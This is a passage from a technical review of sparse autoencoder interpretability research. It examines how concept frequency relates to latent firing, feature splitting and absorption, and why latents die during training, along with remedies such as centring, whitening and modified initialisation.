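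They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the prediction but also fits quite different exponents. The method assumes that each token depends on one quantum, which they consider unlikely. Other theories derive the same scaling laws without discrete skills, for example from the geometry of the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model to training on limited text, where repeated passes do not add new rare skills.

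### Which concepts get their own latent

Templeton and colleagues directly compared concept frequencies with SAEs. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings. They estimated its frequency by searching a sample resembling the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. This search counts some false positives, such as "lead" used as a verb.

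To test whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

Common concepts almost always had a latent and very rare ones usually did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the cutoff was similar in all four categories. In each SAE, the frequency at which a concept was 50% likely to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The table gives this reciprocal, calculated from the reported shares of dead latents.

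| Latents | Dead | Live | 1 / live latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, and the curves for the three SAEs then roughly coincided. They suggest that this is connected to Zipf's law. If concepts follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 and an SAE learns them in order of frequency, an SAE with ten times as many latents should learn concepts that are ten times rarer.

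By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If an SAE needs 100 examples to learn a concept, learning this one would also take 100 billion tokens of data. The largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. Chris Olah of Anthropic makes a similar estimate for San Francisco, where the largest SAE had latents for some neighborhoods but Claude could recall individual coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood has a hundred or more such places, there would be at least a hundred times as many concepts as latents. Olah compares the missing concepts to dark matter because they may be most of the concepts in the model and yet too rare to find.

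The usual test for dead latents also becomes unreliable at these frequencies. A latent that fires on 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ of tokens fires 0.85 times per 10 million tokens on average. If its firings are independent, it has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, in which case Templeton and colleagues would have counted it as dead. Some of the 65% may therefore be latents for rare concepts. The 43% figure could be too high, because a latent for a city or country often also fires on text that describes the place without naming it.

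The experiment has two other limits. An SAE without a dedicated latent for a concept may still represent it by combining latents for broader concepts. The SAE's training data also resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in both may lack a latent because Claude represents it poorly rather than because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it.

### From a concept's frequency to a latent's

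A latent dedicated to one concept can still fire more or less often than the concept occurs. The difference depends on the latent's recall, which is the probability that it fires when the concept is present, and its precision, which is the probability that the concept is present when it fires. Anthropic calls these sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the concept occurs on a fraction q of tokens and the latent fires on a fraction p. The fraction of tokens with both is q × recall, and it is also p × precision. Therefore

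p = q × recall / precision

A latent's frequency matches its concept's frequency only if the latent's recall equals its precision. The Arabic latent from earlier had a precision of 81%, and Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens. At that precision, the latent would fire on 0.16% of tokens if it fired on every Arabic token, and on 0.08% if its recall were only 50%.

Feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, lowers recall. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the eleven shared the original latent's firings equally and never fired together, each would fire an eleventh as often as the original. Whether splitting is an error depends on what counts as a concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found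 one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a small "l". Both are easy to interpret, but neither matches the frequency of the concept "starts with L".

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S" but did not fire on "short", although the language model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's decoder direction.

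They explain absorption as a way to reduce the sparsity penalty. If "short" always implies "starts with S", reconstructing both concepts with separate latents requires both to fire. If the "short" latent instead includes both directions, it can reconstruct both concepts alone while the "starts with S" latent stays off. For two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 and decoder directions of length 1, this reduces the sum of activations from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) and keeps the reconstruction perfect.

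In their synthetic test, one concept was present on 25% of inputs and a second on 5%, but only when the first was also present. The SAE's latent for the first concept fired only when the second was absent, which was on 20% of inputs. It therefore detected the first concept with 100% precision but 80% recall. The latent for the second concept fired at the correct frequency of 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them correctly.

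Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The latent for a general concept could lose most of its firings this way if the concept has many common special cases. Splitting and absorption both tend to remove firings from the latents for common concepts, so they can make the top of the latent frequency distribution flatter than the top of the concept frequency distribution.

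### How sparsity settings change frequencies

The form of the sparsity penalty also affects latent frequencies. The tanh penalty that produced many more high-frequency latents is (A/B)·tanh(Bx) for an activation x. Near zero, it has the same slope as an L1 penalty of strength A, so the two penalties differ mainly for strong activations.

The L1 penalty may keep latents rare by also pushing down their strong activations. The total downward pressure can't be all that matters, because Anthropic found that strengthening the tanh penalty did not remove the high-frequency latents. Varying both A and B over a wide range did not help either, and the effect remains unexplained. Changing the SAE's penalty doesn't change how common concepts are in the language model, so the latent frequencies under at least one of the two penalties must be wrong.

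The true L0 is the average number of concepts present per token, which equals the sum of the concepts' frequencies. If an SAE has one latent per concept but a smaller L0, its latents must fire less often, on average, than the concepts occur.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that the directions of the latents are also wrong when the SAE's L0 doesn't match the true L0. They generated data from 50 correlated concepts with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the concepts correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several concepts, and the latents for the most common concepts were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

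The mixing happens because it reduces the reconstruction loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the correct directions and the same L0. If two concepts often occur together and only one latent can fire, a latent for one concept reconstructs more of the input if it includes part of the other. If the concepts rarely occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other concept. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered from the mixing.

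The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between decoder directions as a clue to it, since latents that mix the same concepts have similar directions. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful near that L0 across over 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. With an L0 of 200, the mean firing frequency would be 0.61%, about six times the 0.1% from the earlier example with k = 32.

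However, a single L0 may not suit all concepts. In the earlier absorption experiments, the latents for first letters were most accurate with an L0 of 25 to 50 in early layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, and the best L0 also varied between letters. SAEs with a lower L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with a higher L0 the reverse. By the formula above, a letter's latent would fire too rarely in a low-L0 SAE and too often in a high-L0 one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that an L0 of 750 on Gemma was too high for some latents and too low for others.

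### Many latents for one common concept

The 2025 scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, introduced earlier, describes how an SAE might divide its latents among concepts. The model treats each latent as serving one concept and the concepts as lying in perpendicular subspaces. Absorption and superposition violate these assumptions, as they acknowledge. The total loss is then

Σ qᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

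Here qᵢ is the frequency of concept i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss when the concept is present, and N is the dictionary size.

For a concept that is simply present or absent, the first latent reduces the loss from 1 to λ, the sparsity penalty for firing, and a second latent doesn't reduce it further. N latents therefore reduce the total loss most when each represents a different one of the N most common concepts.

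Some concepts vary along several dimensions, such as position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, each latent covered an arc. Adding more latents, each with a shorter arc, kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of latents. They model this with the two power laws given earlier, L(n) = n^(−β) for every concept and qᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+α).

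At the best allocation, adding one more latent must reduce the loss by the same amount for every concept, or moving a latent from one concept to another would lower the loss. The reduction for concept i is βqᵢnᵢ^(−1−β), so nᵢ is proportional to qᵢ^(1/(1+β)). In terms of rank, nᵢ is proportional to 1/i^γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). The SAE discovers concepts up to the rank where nᵢ falls to about 1.

If β is larger than α, then γ is below 1, and the sum of 1/i^γ grows without limit as the SAE represents rarer concepts, so the extra latents in a larger dictionary mostly go to new concepts. If β is smaller than α, the sum approaches a constant, so the most common concepts keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary gets.

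| | β > α | β < α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts discovered | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | N^(−α) | N^(−β) |
| Frequency of rarest discovered concept | N^(−(1+α)) | N^(−(1+β)) |

All entries are proportional, and the last row follows from the first. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of discovered concepts only fivefold.

A single concept that can use extra latents can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 where only the most common concept could use extra latents and all others were either present or absent. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million concepts. The allocation rule gives about the same number for β = 0.05, with the other 97 million latents all covering parts of the most common concept.

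The last row of the table applies to the result from Claude, where the cutoff was proportional to about 1/N, with N the number of live latents. The smaller of α and β should therefore be close to zero. If it is α, concepts are Zipf-distributed with an exponent near 1. But if it is β, concepts could have a much steeper distribution and the cutoff would look the same. The experiment therefore supports a long tail but doesn't determine its exponent.

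Under the model, if exactly one of a concept's latents fires whenever the concept is present, and its latents all fire equally often, each fires with frequency qᵢ/nᵢ, which is proportional to qᵢ^(β/(1+β)). For β = 0.05, if one concept is 1,000 times rarer than another, its latents fire only 1.4 times less often. A very steep distribution of concept frequencies could thus produce a nearly flat distribution of latent frequencies.

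It is unclear whether real SAEs do this. On points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, as they would if a concept can vary in strength, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this setup more realistic, and the result the best argument against the worrying case. They also found few latents with nearly identical decoder directions in public SAEs on Gemma, whereas dense coverage of one concept should produce many. In one of these SAEs, the closest neighbor of each such latent was dead over more than 250 million tokens. They speculate that pairs of latents may have moved so close together during training that the sparsity penalty killed one.

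### What a natural frequency can mean

A concept's natural frequency can only be the fraction of tokens in a particular corpus on which it is present. Chemical elements, for example, are more common in chemistry papers than in novels. The fraction also depends on how broad the concept is and on what counts as present. "San Francisco" has one frequency if only its name counts and another if every token in an article about the city counts.

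We can infer how often concepts occur from how often latents fire only if each concept has one latent, and that latent's recall and precision are about equal. For a few public SAEs on Gemma, Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000. They take this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and concepts correspond one to one. But they define the slope as −(1+α), so α would be negative, which the model does not allow. Peter and Søgaard's steeper slopes come from a different range of ranks. Splitting and absorption could explain some of the flatness, but so could a log-normal distribution, which is less steep at low ranks.

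Counting concepts without using latents is safer. Bricken and colleagues did this for Arabic script, and Templeton and colleagues did it for one-word names. For less obvious concepts, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, for their relevance to each of four concepts. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure how reliably its latent fires. Concepts near the cutoff for the largest SAE would be even harder to measure, because each would occur only about twice in a sample of that size.

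## Why do latents die, and can it be prevented at the source?

In every SAE design described so far, the loss can't change the weights of a latent that never fires. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the loss. While latent i is off, its entry zᵢ is zero, and a small change in its encoder weights leaves it at zero, so those weights have no gradient. The gradient on its decoder direction is proportional to zᵢ, so that is zero too. An L1 penalty makes no difference, because λzᵢ also stays at zero while the latent is off.

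Simon and colleagues distinguish two forms of this trap. A latent is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every token. It is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. In both cases, the latent can recover only if something outside it changes, such as the shared bias b or the weights of competing latents.

### What pushes latents into the trap

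Barez and colleagues list three causes of dead latents: initial weights that point in directions with few activations, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that have already captured the common patterns.

The L1 penalty can kill latents before they learn a useful direction, as Anthropic concluded from the ultralow-density cluster. Simon and colleagues isolated the effect with a ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, after adjusting the SAE so that no latents started dead. With the strongest penalty they tried, λ = 0.1, about 80% died during training.

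In a TopK SAE, the pressure comes from competition for the k places. *Explanations that Transfer* reports SAEs on medical search with 9,216 latents, of which 29% were dead with k = 64, 14% with k = 128 and 4% with k = 256. A smaller k leaves fewer firings for each latent, but this does not seem to fully explain the difference. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports SAEs of several sizes trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Some of these have the same ratio of k to dictionary size, and so the same mean firing frequency, about 0.2%. The last two columns give the share of latents that did not fire in 10 million tokens, for the residual stream (the model's main activation vector) at layer 15 and for the output of the attention block in that layer.

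| Latents | k | Dead, residual stream | Dead, attention output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 32 | 27.0% | 68.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 8.0% | 54.7% |
| 65,536 | 128 | 0.4% | 37.1% |

Neither the budget per latent nor the random starting weights can explain these differences. The same fraction of latents is selected for each token in all three SAEs, so they should begin with about the same share of dead latents. The differences must therefore arise during training. A larger k doesn't always reduce the share of dead latents. On Pythia 70M, a small language model, Chaudhry and colleagues found 2.3% of latents dead with k = 16 but 13.9% with k = 32.

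Some latents that lose this competition are counted as dead even though they still fire occasionally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead latents in their synthetic benchmark when L0 was as low as 15, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired, but too rarely to be detected within the window. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions.

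A large learning rate could also kill latents, because one oversized step can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every token. Simon and colleagues say that the learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on synthetic data, but the sweep they cite hardly supports this. With centred inputs, a remedy explained below, fewer than 6% of latents were dead at learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude. Without centring, over 84% were dead at every learning rate except the highest.

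The optimiser adds a subtler version of the problem. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Wang and colleagues argue that these averages go stale while a latent is silent, so its next firing causes an oversized update that may switch it off for good. In their settings, the two averages keep 0.9 and 0.999 of their value at each step, so both are close to zero after several thousand silent steps. A single gradient g then sets them to 0.1g and 0.001g², and the weight moves by 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 times the learning rate. A weight with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per step. Even if the latent doesn't fire again, its weight keeps moving while the average of the gradients fades, for a total of about 32 learning rates.

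Rare latents are most at risk from this because they go the longest without activating. Wang and colleagues use SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's weights and running averages only on steps when the latent has a gradient.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

These pressures all act during training, but many latents are dead before it begins. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many kinds of model and counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on 100,000 held-out examples. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. They found the damage already present in the random starting weights, though they had expected unusual activations to corrupt the gradients and slowly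 spoil training.

Their explanation starts from the average activation vector, μ. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation of a latent with encoder weights wᵢ is

aᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The term wᵢ·μ is a constant shift, the same for every token. The term wᵢ·(x − μ) is the signal, which depends on the token. Suppose one dimension of x is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets +10 on every token and always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never does. Only latents with almost no weight on the dimension can respond to what the token contains. (Anthropic's account of the ultralow-density cluster also involves inputs that are nearly constant, but there the latents drift onto them during training.)

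To measure how far the shift outweighs the signal, Simon and colleagues define

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

where s lists the standard deviation of each dimension across tokens. The expected share of dead latents follows from γ in a few steps.

Each latent's weights start as a random unit vector in d dimensions. The dot product of this vector with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents. The average squared length of x − μ is ‖s‖², the sum of the variances of all dimensions, so a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of ‖s‖/√d across tokens.

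A latent with a negative shift survives if its signal overcomes the shift on at least one of N tokens. If the signal is normal, the expected number of tokens on which it exceeds C standard deviations is exactly one when C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent is then dead if its shift is below −C‖s‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

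P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions has cancelled out, so the formula applies equally to small and large models.

In a TopK SAE a latent must also beat its competitors. When γ is large, shifts differ between latents by much more than any signal can make up, so nearly the same k latents win on every token. The bar is then roughly the shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero. A latent is dead if its shift is more than C‖s‖/√d below this bar:

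P(dead by TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This formula counts every latent that never reaches the top k, including those that are never positive.

The middle layer of ESM3 has a γ of about 8. With C = 4.26, C/γ is 0.53 and Φ(−0.53) is about 0.30, so 30% of latents should start with negative pre-activations on all 100,000 tokens. For k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t_k is 2.42 and Φ(2.42 − 0.53) is 0.97, so only about 240 latents would ever fire. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

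| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The window's length matters much less here than for rare latents. Checking 10 million tokens instead of 100,000 raises C only to 5.2, and at γ = 8 the share of latents that are never positive falls from 30% to 26%. Most of these latents would therefore not fire with their starting weights on any realistic amount of data.

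### How well γ predicts death

On synthetic activations, latent death rose steadily with γ and closely followed the ReLU formula, while the TopK formula became accurate above a γ of about 3. Simon and colleagues got the same result whether they changed γ through the mean or the spread, which supports the claim that their ratio is what matters.

They also measured death at the start of training for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation with γ was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU. These correlations mean that layers with a higher γ tend to have more dead latents, but they don't test the predicted percentages. The percentages do match in some cases, such as AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, which both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of their latents dead.

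The ReLU formula overestimates how many latents die in some layers because real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 tokens is typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. This is enough to activate latents that would be dead according to the formula. Across ESM3 layers with a γ of roughly 5 to 15, the actual death rate was up to 15% below the prediction.

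Simon and colleagues rescale every token before measuring γ, because tokens in vision models vary greatly in overall size. This variation inflates the spread without affecting which latents are selected for any one token. Without rescaling, the correlation within one vision model, DINOv3-7B, is −0.61.

### Why training rescues some latents and not others

Dead latents revive in two ways, one much faster than the other. Simon and colleagues studied this on synthetic data, where they could set γ and freeze parts of the SAE.

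Latents that are dead because of TopK revive when their competitors weaken. At the start, the latents most aligned with μ fire on every token, and they grow stronger as they learn to reconstruct μ. Once they have learned it, their activations shrink again, the activation needed to enter the top k drops sharply, and other latents start to fire. At γ = 20 this took about 200,000 steps, whether or not the bias b was free to change.

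Latents that are dead by ReLU can revive only as b learns μ, because nothing else can raise their pre-activations. When Simon and colleagues froze b, these latents stayed dead permanently. Learning is slow, especially when γ is large. At γ ≤ 5, b reached 99% of μ within about 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it had reached only about 90% after 2 million steps. At γ ≥ 30, it had reached only 50% to 70% by then, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

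The bias b is slow to learn μ for two reasons. The gradient on an encoder weight scales with the size of the input, so a large μ speeds up the weights but not the bias. The live latents therefore capture μ first, which removes most of the error that b would otherwise learn from. With all the weights frozen, b reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

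Two layers with the same γ can therefore recover at different rates, because b must move further when μ is larger in absolute terms. AlphaFold3's μ is about 160 times as long as the μ of ESM3's layer 9. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

Reviving some latents also kills others. As the aligned latents shrink, some active latents sink below zero and become dead by ReLU. These new deaths cancelled 29% of the revivals at γ = 14 and half at γ = 20. From γ = 30 they cancelled nearly all of them, so the total number of dead latents looked flat even though many latents had changed state.

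This turnover explains when AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead latents, is useful. AuxK can train latents that are positive but too small to be selected, which keeps them from sinking below zero during the collapse. It gives no gradient to a latent that is negative on every token, because it also passes pre-activations through a ReLU, and it doesn't make b learn faster. At a γ of 10 to 20, the deaths it can prevent make up much of the lasting damage, so AuxK can make the difference between full recovery and permanent death. At a γ of 30 and above, most of the latents that are dead by ReLU were negative from the start, so AuxK can't train them.

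### Centring the activations

If a constant shift causes latents to die, removing it should help prevent this. Simon and colleagues do so by setting b to the centre of the activations before training starts, which leaves aᵢ = wᵢ·(x − μ). On ESM3, 83% of latents were dead at the start without this step and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, the share dropped from 98% to less than 5%. In the middle layer of ESM3, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout training, compared with about 75% at the end without centring and 25% with AuxK.

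Bricken and colleagues had already started b at the mean, and Gao and colleagues had centred their data, but later work often left this step out because nobody had explained when it mattered. Centring changes little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

The choice of centre can strongly affect how many latents are dead at the start. On four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations distort the ordinary mean. On one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, centring on the mean raised the share of latents that were dead at the start from 55% to 89%. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens barely move it. With this centre, no latents were dead.

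The revived latents appear to be useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7.

| Latents | Concepts, not centred | Concepts, centred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred one four times the size captured 73. This is good evidence that centring frees up capacity, but weak evidence about rare concepts. Simon and colleagues chose the 187 concepts tested from a list of 833, keeping only those that SAEs on an older protein model had already captured moderately well.

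Centring acts once, before the first training step, and adds nothing to the loss that depends on how often a latent fires. It therefore sets no target firing frequency, and the reconstruction loss determines how common or rare each latent becomes. Other methods keep intervening during training whenever a latent has not fired for too long.

It still affects frequencies indirectly. In an uncentred SAE with a high γ, most latents either always fire or never fire, whatever the concepts are. Centring removes this distortion. It also lowers the mean firing frequency of the live latents, because more of them share the fixed budget.

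Centring also helps ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but their L0 is not fixed, so a low death rate can be misleading. On AlphaFold3, JumpReLU SAEs with centring had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired per token when the target was 64.

### When a few directions dominate

Centring failed on the middle layer of one model, Evo1, which works with DNA sequences. It reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. TopK caused all of the remaining deaths.

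The cause is that 4 of the 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) account for 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations. A latent whose random weights align with those four has a pre-activation that varies widely, so it is selected often, while the pre-activations of the others barely change. Live latents had a median variance 2.9 times that of dead ones. Selection also depends on when a latent peaks. A weaker latent can be selected if it peaks when the stronger ones are low, but not if it follows the same pattern as a stronger one and always peaks at the same time.

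PCA whitening removes the imbalance by rotating the activations onto their principal components and rescaling each to the same variance. It eliminated dead latents at the start of training on every model tested. The table covers selected layers and includes the effective rank as a share of all dimensions. Effective rank measures how many directions the variance is spread over.

| Model and layer | Effective rank | Dead, untreated | Dead, centred | Dead, whitened |
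| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 46% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% and centring otherwise. They object to whitening in every case because it changes the loss. After whitening, a direction that had 1,000 times the variance of another counts equally in the loss, although it may contain more of the structure worth finding.

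Whitening has some benefits beyond any effect on dead latents. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. Whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from about 75% to 81%, but lowered the share of variance that the SAE explained by about four percentage points. They converted each reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the loss, so the reweighting that worries Simon and colleagues was probably weaker here. They still suspect that whitening led the SAE to use some of its capacity on noise.

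Low-variance directions might contain rare concepts as well as noise. A concept present with strength h on a fraction q of tokens adds q(1 − q)h² to the variance along its direction. At equal strength, a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ adds about 1/250,000 as much variance as one present half the time. Whitening should therefore amplify both rare concepts and noise, but neither of these studies tests which of them the extra latents represent.

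### Starting latents where the variance is

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach and leave the data alone but move the latents. They had noticed that SAEs on attention outputs have far more dead latents than SAEs on the residual stream. Attention outputs also have a lower effective rank, about 60% of the dimensions compared with about 90%. (These figures are not comparable with the 2% threshold, because Wang and colleagues compute effective rank from standard deviations and Simon and colleagues from variances, which are more concentrated.)

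Their method, active subspace initialization, draws random decoder directions as usual and then projects them onto the directions of highest variance, typically 768 out of 4,096. Each latent's encoder direction starts as a copy of its decoder direction. For SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 50 on Llama's attention outputs, the average number of dead latents fell from 16,144 to 4. AuxK left 55 and had a slightly higher reconstruction error. Projecting onto random directions made the results worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the high-variance directions.

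With a million latents, the new initialization alone left more dead latents than AuxK did. Combining it with SparseAdam reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. This suggests that initialization and stale momentum both contribute to latent death at that scale.

The method did little for the residual stream. It also failed when training began with a high k or L0 and gradually lowered it, apparently because the latents drifted out of the chosen subspace. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that it worked only with one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

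Wang and colleagues say they have shown a correlation between low rank and dead latents but haven't established the cause. Their data include an exception to this correlation. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 of Llama have nearly the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but with k = 32 and 32,768 latents, 46% of latents were dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

Initializing every latent in the high-variance subspace could make an SAE miss rare concepts that lie outside it. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect and found none. With or without their method, hardly any live latents pointed into the low-variance subspace, and the reconstruction error there was almost the same. Either nothing there is strong enough for an SAE of this size to learn, or the subspace contains no separate concepts.

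### Starvation as unstable geometry

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to similarity between decoder directions, rather than to the mean or variance of the data, and call the effect "feature starvation". For a fixed dictionary, the ideal sparse code for an activation vector x minimises reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. If two decoder directions are nearly the same, a tiny change in x can move the whole activation from one latent to the other. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it can't reproduce such jumps. In their account, training then pushes the unstable latents below zero, where they stay.

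Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, changes the loss to

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁Σwᵢzᵢ + λ₂Σzᵢ²

The squared penalty makes the ideal code change smoothly. If two latents have the same direction, splitting an activation of h equally between them reduces the penalty from λ₂h² to λ₂h²/2, so the ideal code no longer jumps from one to the other. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the ideal code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the size of the change in x. For the value they use on Llama, λ₂ = 10⁻⁴, this factor is about 35, a fairly loose bound.

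The weights wᵢ adapt the L1 penalty to each latent. The SAE keeps a running average of each latent's activation over all tokens, and the mean of these averages for the most active latents, usually the top 5%. On Llama, wᵢ is the square root of that mean divided by the latent's own average, limited to between 0.01 and 10. All weights are 1 for the first 4,000 steps, to give latents time to develop.

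The results are mixed. The first two columns below describe the SAEs, and each remaining pair gives the TopK value, then the new method's value. A latent counts as dead if it doesn't fire in 10,000 steps.

| Model | L0, approximately | Dead | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 68% / 63% |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 76% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88% / 55% | 51% / 20% |
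| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80% / 39% | 66% / 47% |

On Llama, the SAEs have fewer dead latents but reconstruct much less of their input. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some latents remain dead because 400 million tokens may be too few to activate highly specialised latents in a dictionary of 131,072.

The TopK baseline is also unusually weak. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on practically the same layer of the same model, and with k = 128 and 65,536 latents, only 0.4% were dead. Their dictionary was half the size, but they also used twice as many tokens, a learning rate about a twelfth as high, and matching encoder and decoder directions at the start. Chaudhry and colleagues started b at zero and used no AuxK, partly to see whether their method could do without such aids. The comparison suggests that much of the 80% death on Llama comes from how the baseline was trained, and that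 unstable geometry explains at most part of it.

It is also unclear why the new method works. Chaudhry and colleagues say that highly active latents receive a larger penalty, which stops them from dominating and lets underused ones activate. Their formula does the reverse, because the penalty weight wᵢ grows as a latent's average activation falls. Elsewhere in the same work, they say inactive latents get the largest penalties, which agrees with the formula.

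If the SAEs follow the formula, the penalty may work against rare concepts. A latent's average activation over all tokens is its firing frequency times its average strength when it fires, so a rare latent has a low average even if it fires strongly and correctly. In the earlier shifted Zipf example, with 32,768 latents and k = 32, the top 5% fire on 1.26% of tokens on average. If all latents fire equally strongly, the most common one gets a weight of 0.16, the median one 7.4 and the rarest the maximum of 10. For a single latent whose direction matches a concept of strength h, the best activation is zero unless h exceeds λ₁wᵢ. This threshold is about 60 times as high for the rarest concept as for the most common one.

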